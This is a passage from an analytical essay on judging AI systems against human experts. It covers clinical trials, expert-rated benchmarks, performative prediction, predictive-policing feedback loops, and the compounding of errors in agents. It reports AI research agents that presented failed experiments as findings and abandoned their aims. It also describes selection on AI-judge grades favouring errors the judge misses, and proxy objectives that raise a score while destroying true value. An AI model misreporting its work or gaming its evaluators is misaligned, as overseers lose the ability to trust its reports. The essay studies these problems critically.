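If the tool really cut treatment failure by 16%, as it cut diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the odds ratio would be about 0.84, well inside the interval. A trial would need roughly 55,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, even if it could randomise each patient separately. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 10,000. It ruled out large harms, but a modest benefit remained as likely as none, or perhaps slightly more likely.

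Two weeks is also too short to learn much about chronic disease. Clinicians with the AI classified slightly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% versus 54%), and nobody will know for years whether those patients were worse off. Following patients for longer would help, but the AI would be several generations out of date by the time the results were available.

All three studies tested AI as an assistant, so supporters of the accuracy argument can reply that the people using it limited the results. The Kenyan trial partly supports this. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6%. Outcomes may not have improved because clinicians ignored good advice.

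The Nigerian results point the other way. The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones, but removing the workers would not have made the advice better. When the researchers gave the AI the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers and the physicians. An AI that questioned patients itself might do better still, as it did in Zeltzer's study, but none of the three African studies tested that.

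### Disputed outcomes

No later event will prove that a treatment plan for a fictional patient was right, or that one legal memo was better than another. For work like this, researchers ask experts to rate it and treat the ratings as the correct answers, or "ground truth."

Two studies published in *Nature* in June 2026 tested AI agents that manage a patient over several steps. They show the difference between checking decisions against known cases and having only ratings. MIRA, from Jakob Kather's group in Dresden, works inside an electronic health record, where it looks up information, orders tests and prepares a diagnosis and treatment. According to Nature Asia, its evaluation used data from more than 500 real emergency department cases. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* gives MIRA's diagnostic accuracy as nearly 88%, compared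 with 78% for a panel of physicians.

TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes its tests as retrospective simulations, which involved real patients whom the agent did not treat. If the agent orders a scan that the original doctors did not, the past record may not contain the result, so the agent's path has to stay close to the one the doctors took. This is a form of selective labels, and it limits what such a simulation can show about an agent that would have managed the patient differently.

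The other study tested a newer version of Google's AMIE against 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Actors played the patients, so there were no health outcomes to compare, and 30 physicians supplied the ratings. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, reports that by the third visit AMIE's management plans scored 98% and the physicians' plans 81%. AMIE also scored higher on treatment precision (95% to 67%) and agreement with guidelines (100% to 86%).

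Overall, the study found AMIE non-inferior to the physicians, meaning it was not worse by more than a set margin. The conversations were text only, which kept the raters from knowing who had written each plan but also kept the physicians from seeing or hearing much of what they usually notice. AMIE's developers say, in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, that it is "not ready for real-world translation", and Kather says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians.

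OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark, applies blind rating to a wider range of professional work. Practitioners from 44 occupations compare work by an AI, such as a document or spreadsheet, with work by an experienced professional, without knowing which is which. At launch, the raters judged the best model's work to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI has reported considerably higher figures for later models. The tasks come with the brief and files already prepared, much like medical vignettes. Raters can judge whether a sales plan is clear and sensible, but they can't observe whether it would have led to any sales.

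### When the experts reject the work

Experts have rated AI unfavorably where the task was more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to computers for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

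The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers criticized their arbitrary choices of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The agents tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

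These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and having spent months on the same question, they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But the agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds, so it is hard to blame the rejections on human prejudice. The bigger weakness is that there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models.

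An alternative is to send AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers who don't know who wrote them. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. This inconsistency also makes it easy to publicize a lucky success. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it need not disclose the rejections.

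The original authors judged every paper that the agents submitted, and they know far more about the question than a typical reviewer does. For a task without a right answer, their judgments are probably better evidence than a blind review by someone who has only a few hours. By contrast, agents have already beaten human experts on research tasks that a program can score, such as training a small model faster. The two kinds of task may require different abilities. Agents may also simply be better at whatever developers can measure, because developers can train them on it.

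### Judging an AI that may be better than the experts

Expert ratings can also mislead when the AI may already be better than the experts. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of the questions. An AI that copies the expert exactly, mistakes included, will agree on 100%, so scoring by agreement with the expert will rank the copy above the more accurate AI.

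The agreement rate alone is little help in judging whether the AI or the expert is better. If an expert who is right 80% of the time agrees with an AI on 74% of the questions, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. At the bottom of that range the expert is right in every disagreement, and at the top the AI is right every time the expert is wrong. High agreement does show that the AI seldom makes mistakes the expert would notice, but it can't show that the expert's oversight would make the AI's decisions worse. It is useful to a regulator deciding whether a system is as safe as a doctor, which is roughly how Utah has used physicians' agreement with an AI that renews prescriptions.

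One reply is that people can often recognise better work than they can produce. A mathematician may be able to check a proof she could never have found, so a blind comparison can show that an AI has overtaken the people judging it. This reply is good for proofs and for code that somebody can run, but weaker for medical notes, because raters can judge only what they are shown. The academic physicians in Nigeria preferred the AI-assisted plans, while colleagues who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

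Another reply is to use better experts than the ones the AI would replace. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. A panel with plenty of time can therefore detect that an AI is better than one busy doctor, even if it couldn't rank two AIs that are both better than the panel. However, doctors share textbooks and training, so their mistakes are related and the gain from a panel is smaller.

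Where possible, the most useful response is to stop treating the expert's answer as the truth and investigate the cases where the AI and the expert disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect which is more accurate and need no checking for this comparison. In 1,000 questions like those above, they would disagree on 260, with the AI right on 180 and the expert on 80. A researcher who used a biopsy, a second scan or longer follow-up to settle a random 100 of the 260 would expect to find the AI right in about 69, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The Wisconsin analysis also relied on the fact that agreements don't affect the comparison, and the laboratory tests in Nigeria served a similar purpose for three diseases.

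Investigating disagreements requires people who decide some cases without first seeing the AI's answer. If they see it first, automation bias will lead them to accept some answers they would otherwise have disagreed with. A hospital that let an AI decide alone could still ask doctors to judge a random sample of cases independently, which would cost much less than having them review every case.

No test like a biopsy can settle whether a research plan or business strategy is good, so experts will still have to judge them. It helps if they give reasons instead of scores, because other people can check the reasons. For example, a third person can check the objection that a dataset is too small to support a conclusion, whether or not the objector could have written a better paper. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and invite other specialists to judge the work. For the question whose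 original paper is now public, they also published the logs and the agent's paper. Specific objections can establish that a piece of work is bad, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is good, because the reviewer may have missed a subtle mistake.

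## When decisions change the outcomes used to score them

Outcomes can be complete, prompt and undisputed and still be misleading, because the decisions being scored may have helped produce them. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate. If the higher payments then push the borrower into default, the bank's records will show a correct forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it forecasts. Traffic forecasts are performative when drivers change their routes in response, and stock forecasts are when investors trade on them. Rain forecasts and diagnoses don't influence what they predict, but a prognosis can, because doctors use it to choose the treatment.

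### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss (the penalty for errors) on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with D(θ), the cases and outcomes that arise when people act on the model θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

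Here z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on that case.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, meaning that it does at least as well as any other model when each is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce. A performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model when all are tested on the data that the stable model's deployment produces. If a bank deploys a stable model, collects new data and trains a new model on them, it gets the same model back.

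Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose odds shift towards the forecast. The same arithmetic can describe borrowers. Suppose that 70% of a risky group would default if forecasts had no effect, and that each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate, because lenders charge more interest. For a safer group, the corresponding rate is 30%, and each point by which the forecast falls below 50% subtracts 0.2 points, because lenders charge less. Forecasts are scored by squared error.

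| Model | Forecast for the risky group | Share that defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before any model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A bank that starts with the first model sees 74% of the group default, retrains, and forecasts 74%. Then 74.8% default, and after a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75%. The optimal model overstates the risk, which pushes more of the risky group into default and more of the safe group out of it. Outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict, so minimising performative risk can favour a model that makes people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

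Retraining reliably leads to a stable model only if, roughly, a small change in the model changes the data little and the loss curves upwards steadily on both sides of its minimum. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Without these conditions, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and retraining can end at the model with the highest performative risk. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of the field, compares stable models to echo chambers because each one looks optimal on the data it produces.

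### A model that improves as patients die

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients and treats all of them. In group A 50 survive, and in group B 90 survive. A model that predicts death for everyone in A and survival for everyone in B is right about 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%. The hospital then decides that treating group A is futile and stops. Of the next 100 patients in each group, 30 survive in A and 90 still survive in B. The model is now right about 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%, because 20 more patients died.

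If a doctor overruled the model and kept treating group A, those 20 people would live, and the model's accuracy would drop back to 70%. An evaluation based only on accuracy would count this as human interference making the AI worse.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. They measure accuracy by the AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the example above, the AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.81. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on its forecasts, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

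Their theorem covers a simple setting in which doctors who used to treat everyone or no one now treat according to the forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. Some models in this setting are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, and doctors start to reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the AUC will hold steady or rise. The model does harm if doctors withdraw the treatment from a group it was helping, or start giving it to a group it hurts. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good validation study can't rule out the harm.

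The main illustration is a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of useless radiotherapy. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model still distinguishes the groups as well as before.

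Another common check is calibration, which means that events with a forecast of 50% happen half of the time. Checking calibration would detect the change in the two-group example if the model gave probabilities. A model that forecast 50% survival for group A and 90% for group B would be calibrated until the hospital stopped treating group A and survival there fell to 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if treatment hasn't changed or the change has made no difference to anyone.

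But a hospital that found the mismatch would probably retrain the model. The new forecast for group A would be 30%, the hospital would still withhold treatment, and 30% would survive. The retrained model is calibrated and performatively stable. Its average squared error is 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the original model when everyone got treatment, so withholding treatment is an improvement on this measure. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) generalises the problem to predictors that influence outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from what happens.

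Accuracy scores leave out what would have happened without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of performative risk compares deployed models with one another but not with deploying no model. In the two-group example, deploying the model lowers survival from 70% to 60%, and no amount of data on the model's errors would reveal that drop.

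Forecasts can also come true because the people they describe adapt to them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants repeated a choice task five times while an AI predicted their choices. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought the AI was learning.

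### Predictive policing

Kristian Lum and William Isaac described a feedback loop in policing in 2016, which Lum summarised in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there, on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Their estimates from survey data suggested that people used illegal drugs at about the same rate across the city. But according to an article from the American Mathematical Society, some neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac simulated the extra crimes those officers would find and added them to the data, the forecasts moved further from the true rates.

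PredPol responded in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, also noted that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had given to police. The study therefore shows how such a loop could arise, but not that it happened in Oakland.

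In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop as an urn that holds red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each ends up with depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. With one of each, every split is equally likely in the long run. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second area, because patrols find crime only where they are sent, and the crime they find leads to more patrols there.

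That result assumes that the data contain only crimes that officers discover. Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where the patrols go. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper sends 53.6% of patrols to the second area, when the correct share is 52.4%. The error grows with the gap between the areas. For the two busiest parts of Oakland, the formula gives the first about 60% of patrols when its share of the crime is 57%. These distortions are much smaller than the 10-and-11 example suggests, but they depend on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

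Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy. If police go to one area 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. The remedy works only while police still visit both areas, because no correction can account for crimes in an area they never visit.

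In the policing loop, patrols can change the record of crime without changing the amount of crime, whereas the hospital changed how many people died. A better record would fix the policing forecasts, but even a perfect record of the deaths in group A would make the hospital's model look good.

### Predictions that succeed by failing

A forecast can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient with sepsis is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy might switch off a model that is saving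 lives.

Suppose the hospital with two groups had given group A extra care because the model predicted those patients would die, and 70 of them had survived. The three possible responses to the same model would then compare as follows.

| Response to the model | Deaths among 200 patients | Model's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep treating everyone as before | 60 | 70% | 0.74 |
| Stop treating group A | 80 | 80% | 0.81 |
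| Give group A extra care | 40 | 60% | 0.66 |

Ranking the three by accuracy reverses their correct order. But falling accuracy is not necessarily a good sign, because accuracy may also fall when a model becomes out of date. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a change in the AUC becomes informative once one knows what doctors did before and what they do now.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
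|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table is only as good as its assumptions. Real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and their patients change over time.

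### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The best test of a system meant to prevent the outcomes it predicts comes from schools. Starting in 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction gave schools a forecast of each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The forecast used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and characteristics of the school. The system classified about 11% of students as high-risk, and the department recommended that schools attend to them first.

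Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students. The forecasts of on-time graduation sorted them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate-risk category and fewer than 70% in the high-risk category.

To find out whether the warnings helped, they compared students just on either side of the line between two risk categories. These students are almost identical apart from the label, so a gap in their graduation rates estimates the label's effect. Being labeled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include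 zero.

The warnings may therefore have had no effect or a substantial one. A gain of five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also measures the label's effect only on students near a cutoff, so it provides little evidence about those at the greatest risk. Still, two randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere found little effect. The larger, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades.

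One likely reason is that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which also notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Another likely reason is that identifying at-risk students was not the main difficulty. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates just as much as using individual scores, even though individual scores are slightly more accurate.

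Wisconsin's accuracy figures could not have settled the matter either way. An earlier study had estimated the AUC at 0.86, so it seems to have fallen. By the last row of the table above, a fall would be a sign of success, since schools had no such warnings before and were now supposed to help the students at highest risk. But the two figures came from different studies, and ordinary decay could explain the difference. The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings worked, but the gap was far too large for that explanation. About 80% of White students with scores of around 0.35 graduated.

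### When nobody decides without the system

In each of these cases, researchers could detect an effect only because they had something to compare it with. The deaths in group A look excessive compared with the past, when half of such patients survived. That comparison becomes less useful as treatments improve. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that denies patients ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. In their illustration, predicted survival for stem-cell transplant patients starts at 9%. None of them gets ECMO, so they die, and after retraining the prediction is 0%. If ECMO improved enough in the meantime to save a third of them, the hospital's data would not show it.

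Data from other hospitals might reveal the error. If some of them still offer ECMO to these patients, their results will contradict the model, just as the lenient judges' releases in New York revealed the strict judges' mistakes. If every hospital uses the same model, no such patients get ECMO anywhere, and the forecast of 0% comes true everywhere. The error is then much harder to find, even though the model is no worse than when only one hospital used it.

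The hospital could not even count the deaths that the model caused. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that only change how it comes about. Of the 70 people who died in group A after the hospital stopped treating them, about 50 would have died anyway, but the records of all 70 look the same.

Evaluation can also lose its independence. Hospitals increasingly have more AI-written notes and advice than doctors can review, so developers use AI judges, models that grade another system's output. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that once developers use a judge's grades to choose or train a system, the judge becomes part of the treatment. Selection then favours errors the judge overlooks, and the grades improve whether or not the care does. They call for an independent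 clinical test of every change prompted by a judge's grades.

### Keeping a comparison group

The most direct remedy is a random holdout, a small share of cases that people decide without the system. If the hospital kept treating a random tenth of group A, it could compare their survival with that of the rest of the group. It would need about 540 patients, including 54 in the holdout, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 30% survival.

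Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases, but a system that makes a large share of all decisions has them. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a year about patients like these and lowers survival from 50% to 48%, causing 20,000 extra deaths. A holdout of about 4,900 patients, half of one percent, would probably be enough to detect the drop within the year. Concentrating decisions in one system removes the natural comparison, but it also means that an artificial one needs only a small share of the patients.

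If the system is better than the alternative, people in the holdout get worse decisions, and someone has to justify that to them. Doctors who see the system's forecasts all day may also apply what they have learned from them to the patients they are supposed to judge without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Doctors who have relied on the system for years may have lost some of their skill, and the comparison would then exaggerate the system's benefit.

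Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without the model. This keeps the two kinds of practice separate, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be obsolete. Researchers can also compare participants with people outside the experiment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared patients who received health advice from an AI with a control group and with patients who had no contact with the experiment. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines to the patients with AI advice than to either of the other groups. The control group's overall prescribing rate matched that of the patients outside the experiment, which makes it unlikely that the experiment itself changed behaviour. If every patient in the region had consulted the same AI, the lower rate would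 have looked normal because there would have been no patients without AI advice to compare them with.

A staggered rollout introduces the system in one place after another, in random order, and compares those places with the ones still waiting. This takes little extra effort, since few organisations can deploy everywhere at once. But the comparison group disappears when the rollout ends, so the design can't detect harm that develops later, as patients, treatments or the model change. A sharp cutoff like Wisconsin's allows comparison for longer and requires no randomisation, but it only shows the effect of the label on people near the cutoff.

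Causal modelling tries to avoid the need for a new experiment. The model estimates a patient's chance of survival with the treatment and without it, rather than just forecasting whether the patient will survive. For group A it would give 50% with treatment and 30% without, so doctors would not mistake a poor prognosis for a reason to stop treating. Most existing models don't make this comparison. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, point out that developers usually train them on data that include patients who have already had the treatment. If doctors always treat a dangerous condition aggressively, patients with it may do well, and a model could learn that the condition is harmless.

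Causal models are better for choosing treatments, but they need data from patients who were treated and similar patients who were not. Randomised trials supply such data. Ordinary records do so only if they include whatever led doctors to treat one patient and not another, as with the relatives in the courtroom. Once a system has stopped all treatment of a group, new records contain no treated patients from it, and a causal model must rely on old data. Causal modelling can therefore reduce how many harmful policies hospitals adopt, but holdouts are still needed to catch the rest.

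### Human decisions are performative too

Defenders of the accuracy argument can reply that human decisions were changing the outcomes used to score them long before computers. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives his definition as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* observes that when doctors judge treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient usually dies, which seems to prove them right. PredPol's founders made a similar reply about policing. The Markup reports that their own study in Los Angeles found arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the areas to patrol.

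The reply is correct but incomplete. A doctor's record of accurate prognoses is as suspect as a model's, and the hospital in the example could have abandoned group A on a respected consultant's advice. Performativity is therefore a reason to distrust any comparison of human and model accuracy on tasks where the forecast affects the outcome, whichever side the comparison favors, but it is not a reason to prefer human decisions in general.

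One advantage of human decisions is that doctors decide differently from one another, which provides evidence for comparing their decisions. This advantage is limited, because a whole profession can be wrong in the same way for decades. Replacing doctors with several independent systems would preserve some of the disagreement, provided the systems hadn't learned from the same data.

Software has an advantage over doctors here, because a hospital can program a model to withhold its predictions for a random 1% of cases but can't ask a doctor to forget her prognosis for 1% of her patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which is easier with a database than with a doctor's memory. Careful operators could therefore learn more about an AI system's mistakes than the medical profession has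 learned about its own. But someone would have to insist on withholding those predictions, since an operator whose model seems to get more accurate every year has little reason to pay for this test. That person would also need the power to change the system when the results are bad.

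## What changes when the system acts instead of predicting

Most of the evidence so far concerns systems that return an answer, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a care plan, for someone else to act on. Premise 4 of the accuracy argument is that the work people would delegate to advanced AI resembles the tasks in those studies. Much of that work would go to AI agents, which carry out actions themselves.

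*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora, with beach time and some "cool experiences". Within an hour the agent has booked and paid for everything. A static predictor could help the same traveller by estimating the chance that the air fare will rise before Friday.

| | Predictor (will the fare rise?) | Agent (book the trip) |
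|---|---|---|
| Output | One probability | Searches, messages, bookings and payments |
| Range of possible actions | A number between 0 and 1 | Anything its tools and permissions allow |
| Number of steps | One | Dozens or hundreds |
| Who frames the problem | Whoever set the question | Partly the agent |
| Worst possible error | A wrong forecast, which the traveller can ignore | Lost money, a ruined holiday or harm to other people |

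The traveller's request leaves the agent to decide what counts as a cool experience, whether a refundable ticket is worth the extra cost, and when to stop looking. The fare predictor makes no such choices, because whoever set its question also chose its data and the form of its answer.

People still set most of the tasks that agents do today. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning was a small part of the agents' activity, and much of the rest was coding, troubleshooting and monitoring. By March 2028 OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions with less supervision. Premise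 4 fits the intern better than it would fit the researcher.

The worst possible error depends on what the agent has access to. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and a small shop in Anthropic's office where customers talked the AI manager into selling at a loss. The losses were small because the budgets were small. Desai and Riedl argue that software can also limit losses, since agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. For example, a restaurant's API could reject an order for a thousand pizzas. This is a good argument for harms that somebody anticipated.

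### Which conditions an agent's work meets

The conditions under which we can expect a statistical rule to match or beat an expert hold to varying degrees for agents. The table adds a third task, fixing a software bug when automated tests are available.

| Condition | Forecasting a fare | Fixing a bug that has tests | Booking a whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes | Yes | No, but the tests reduce them to pass or fail | No |
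| Machine-readable data | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Both sides have the same data | Yes | Usually | Only if the traveller's tastes are in writing |
| Stable population | Roughly | Roughly | Less so, since each booking changes the remaining options |
| Prompt, reliable labels | Yes, on Friday | Prompt, but the tests miss some faults | Late, and only for the trip taken |
| Averages over many cases are what matters | Yes | Usually | Only if no single error is ruinous |

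Researchers can score bug fixing automatically because it meets enough of the conditions, whereas booking the trip fails most of them. This is one reason so much of the evidence about agents comes from software.

The derivation of the rule's advantage also assumes that one forecast has no effect on the penalty for another, but an agent's steps affect each other. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight to the wrong island in step 3, the best hotel in step 10 may be one that would otherwise make no sense. Scoring each step separately would therefore not show whether the agent planned the trip well.

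Relins and Birks (2026) argue more generally, in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, that the builder of a narrow tool must define the task, collect labelled examples and measure the error, so the tool comes with an error rate. They contrast this with a general-purpose model, which can attempt a new task as soon as someone writes a prompt, without anyone having to decide what a correct answer would look like. The model's output is often a long piece of prose, which can mislead as a whole even if no single statement in it is wrong.

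Their paper, a preprint about policing, concludes that police should pause operational use of such models until evidence exists for each task. It probably goes too far in claiming that nobody can quantify the accuracy of open-ended output, since blind ratings by experts do so, though imperfectly. But if they are right that accuracy is unknown, nobody can claim that the AI is more accurate than the officers, and the accuracy argument has no basis.

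### Small errors over many steps

An accuracy of 99% would be outstanding for a diagnosis but may be far too low for a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the task. Its chance of completing an n-step task is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. To complete 90% of its 100-step tasks, it could make only about one error per 950 steps.

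Agents can notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r).

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
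| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repair is very valuable, so the 37% figure alone is a poor argument against agents. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices and can undo. Software suits repair well, because a faulty program often crashes at once and the agent can restore the earlier version. If an agent books flights for the wrong week, perhaps nobody will notice until the traveller reaches the airport.

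Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they all come from misreading the instructions, they will cluster in a few runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% succeed. Clustering makes the 37% estimate too low, but it also makes errors harder to repair, because an agent that has misread its instructions will check its work against the same misreading.

This is a reason to measure success over whole tasks, as researchers who test agents generally do, and to check whether the agent or a person corrected the mistakes. It isn't a reason to prefer a human travel agent, since people make mistakes in long tasks too. eWeek reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. If those interventions were all necessary, the agents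 would have completed fewer than half of these tasks alone. But some interventions may have been trivial, and the latest models may need fewer. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's success charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

### When the goal leaves something out

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can do harm if its goal is misspecified. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identified conditions under which this harm has no limit. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people care about, and the true value U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's objective is a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

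Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. The numbers below are one example of what happens under these rules.

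| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement start out too low. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being from each gain in the proxy outweighs the benefit. The proxy rises throughout, so an evaluation scored by the proxy would show steady improvement.

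The loss in this example is moderate because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem is that optimising the proxy will eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the agent uses, if the following conditions hold:

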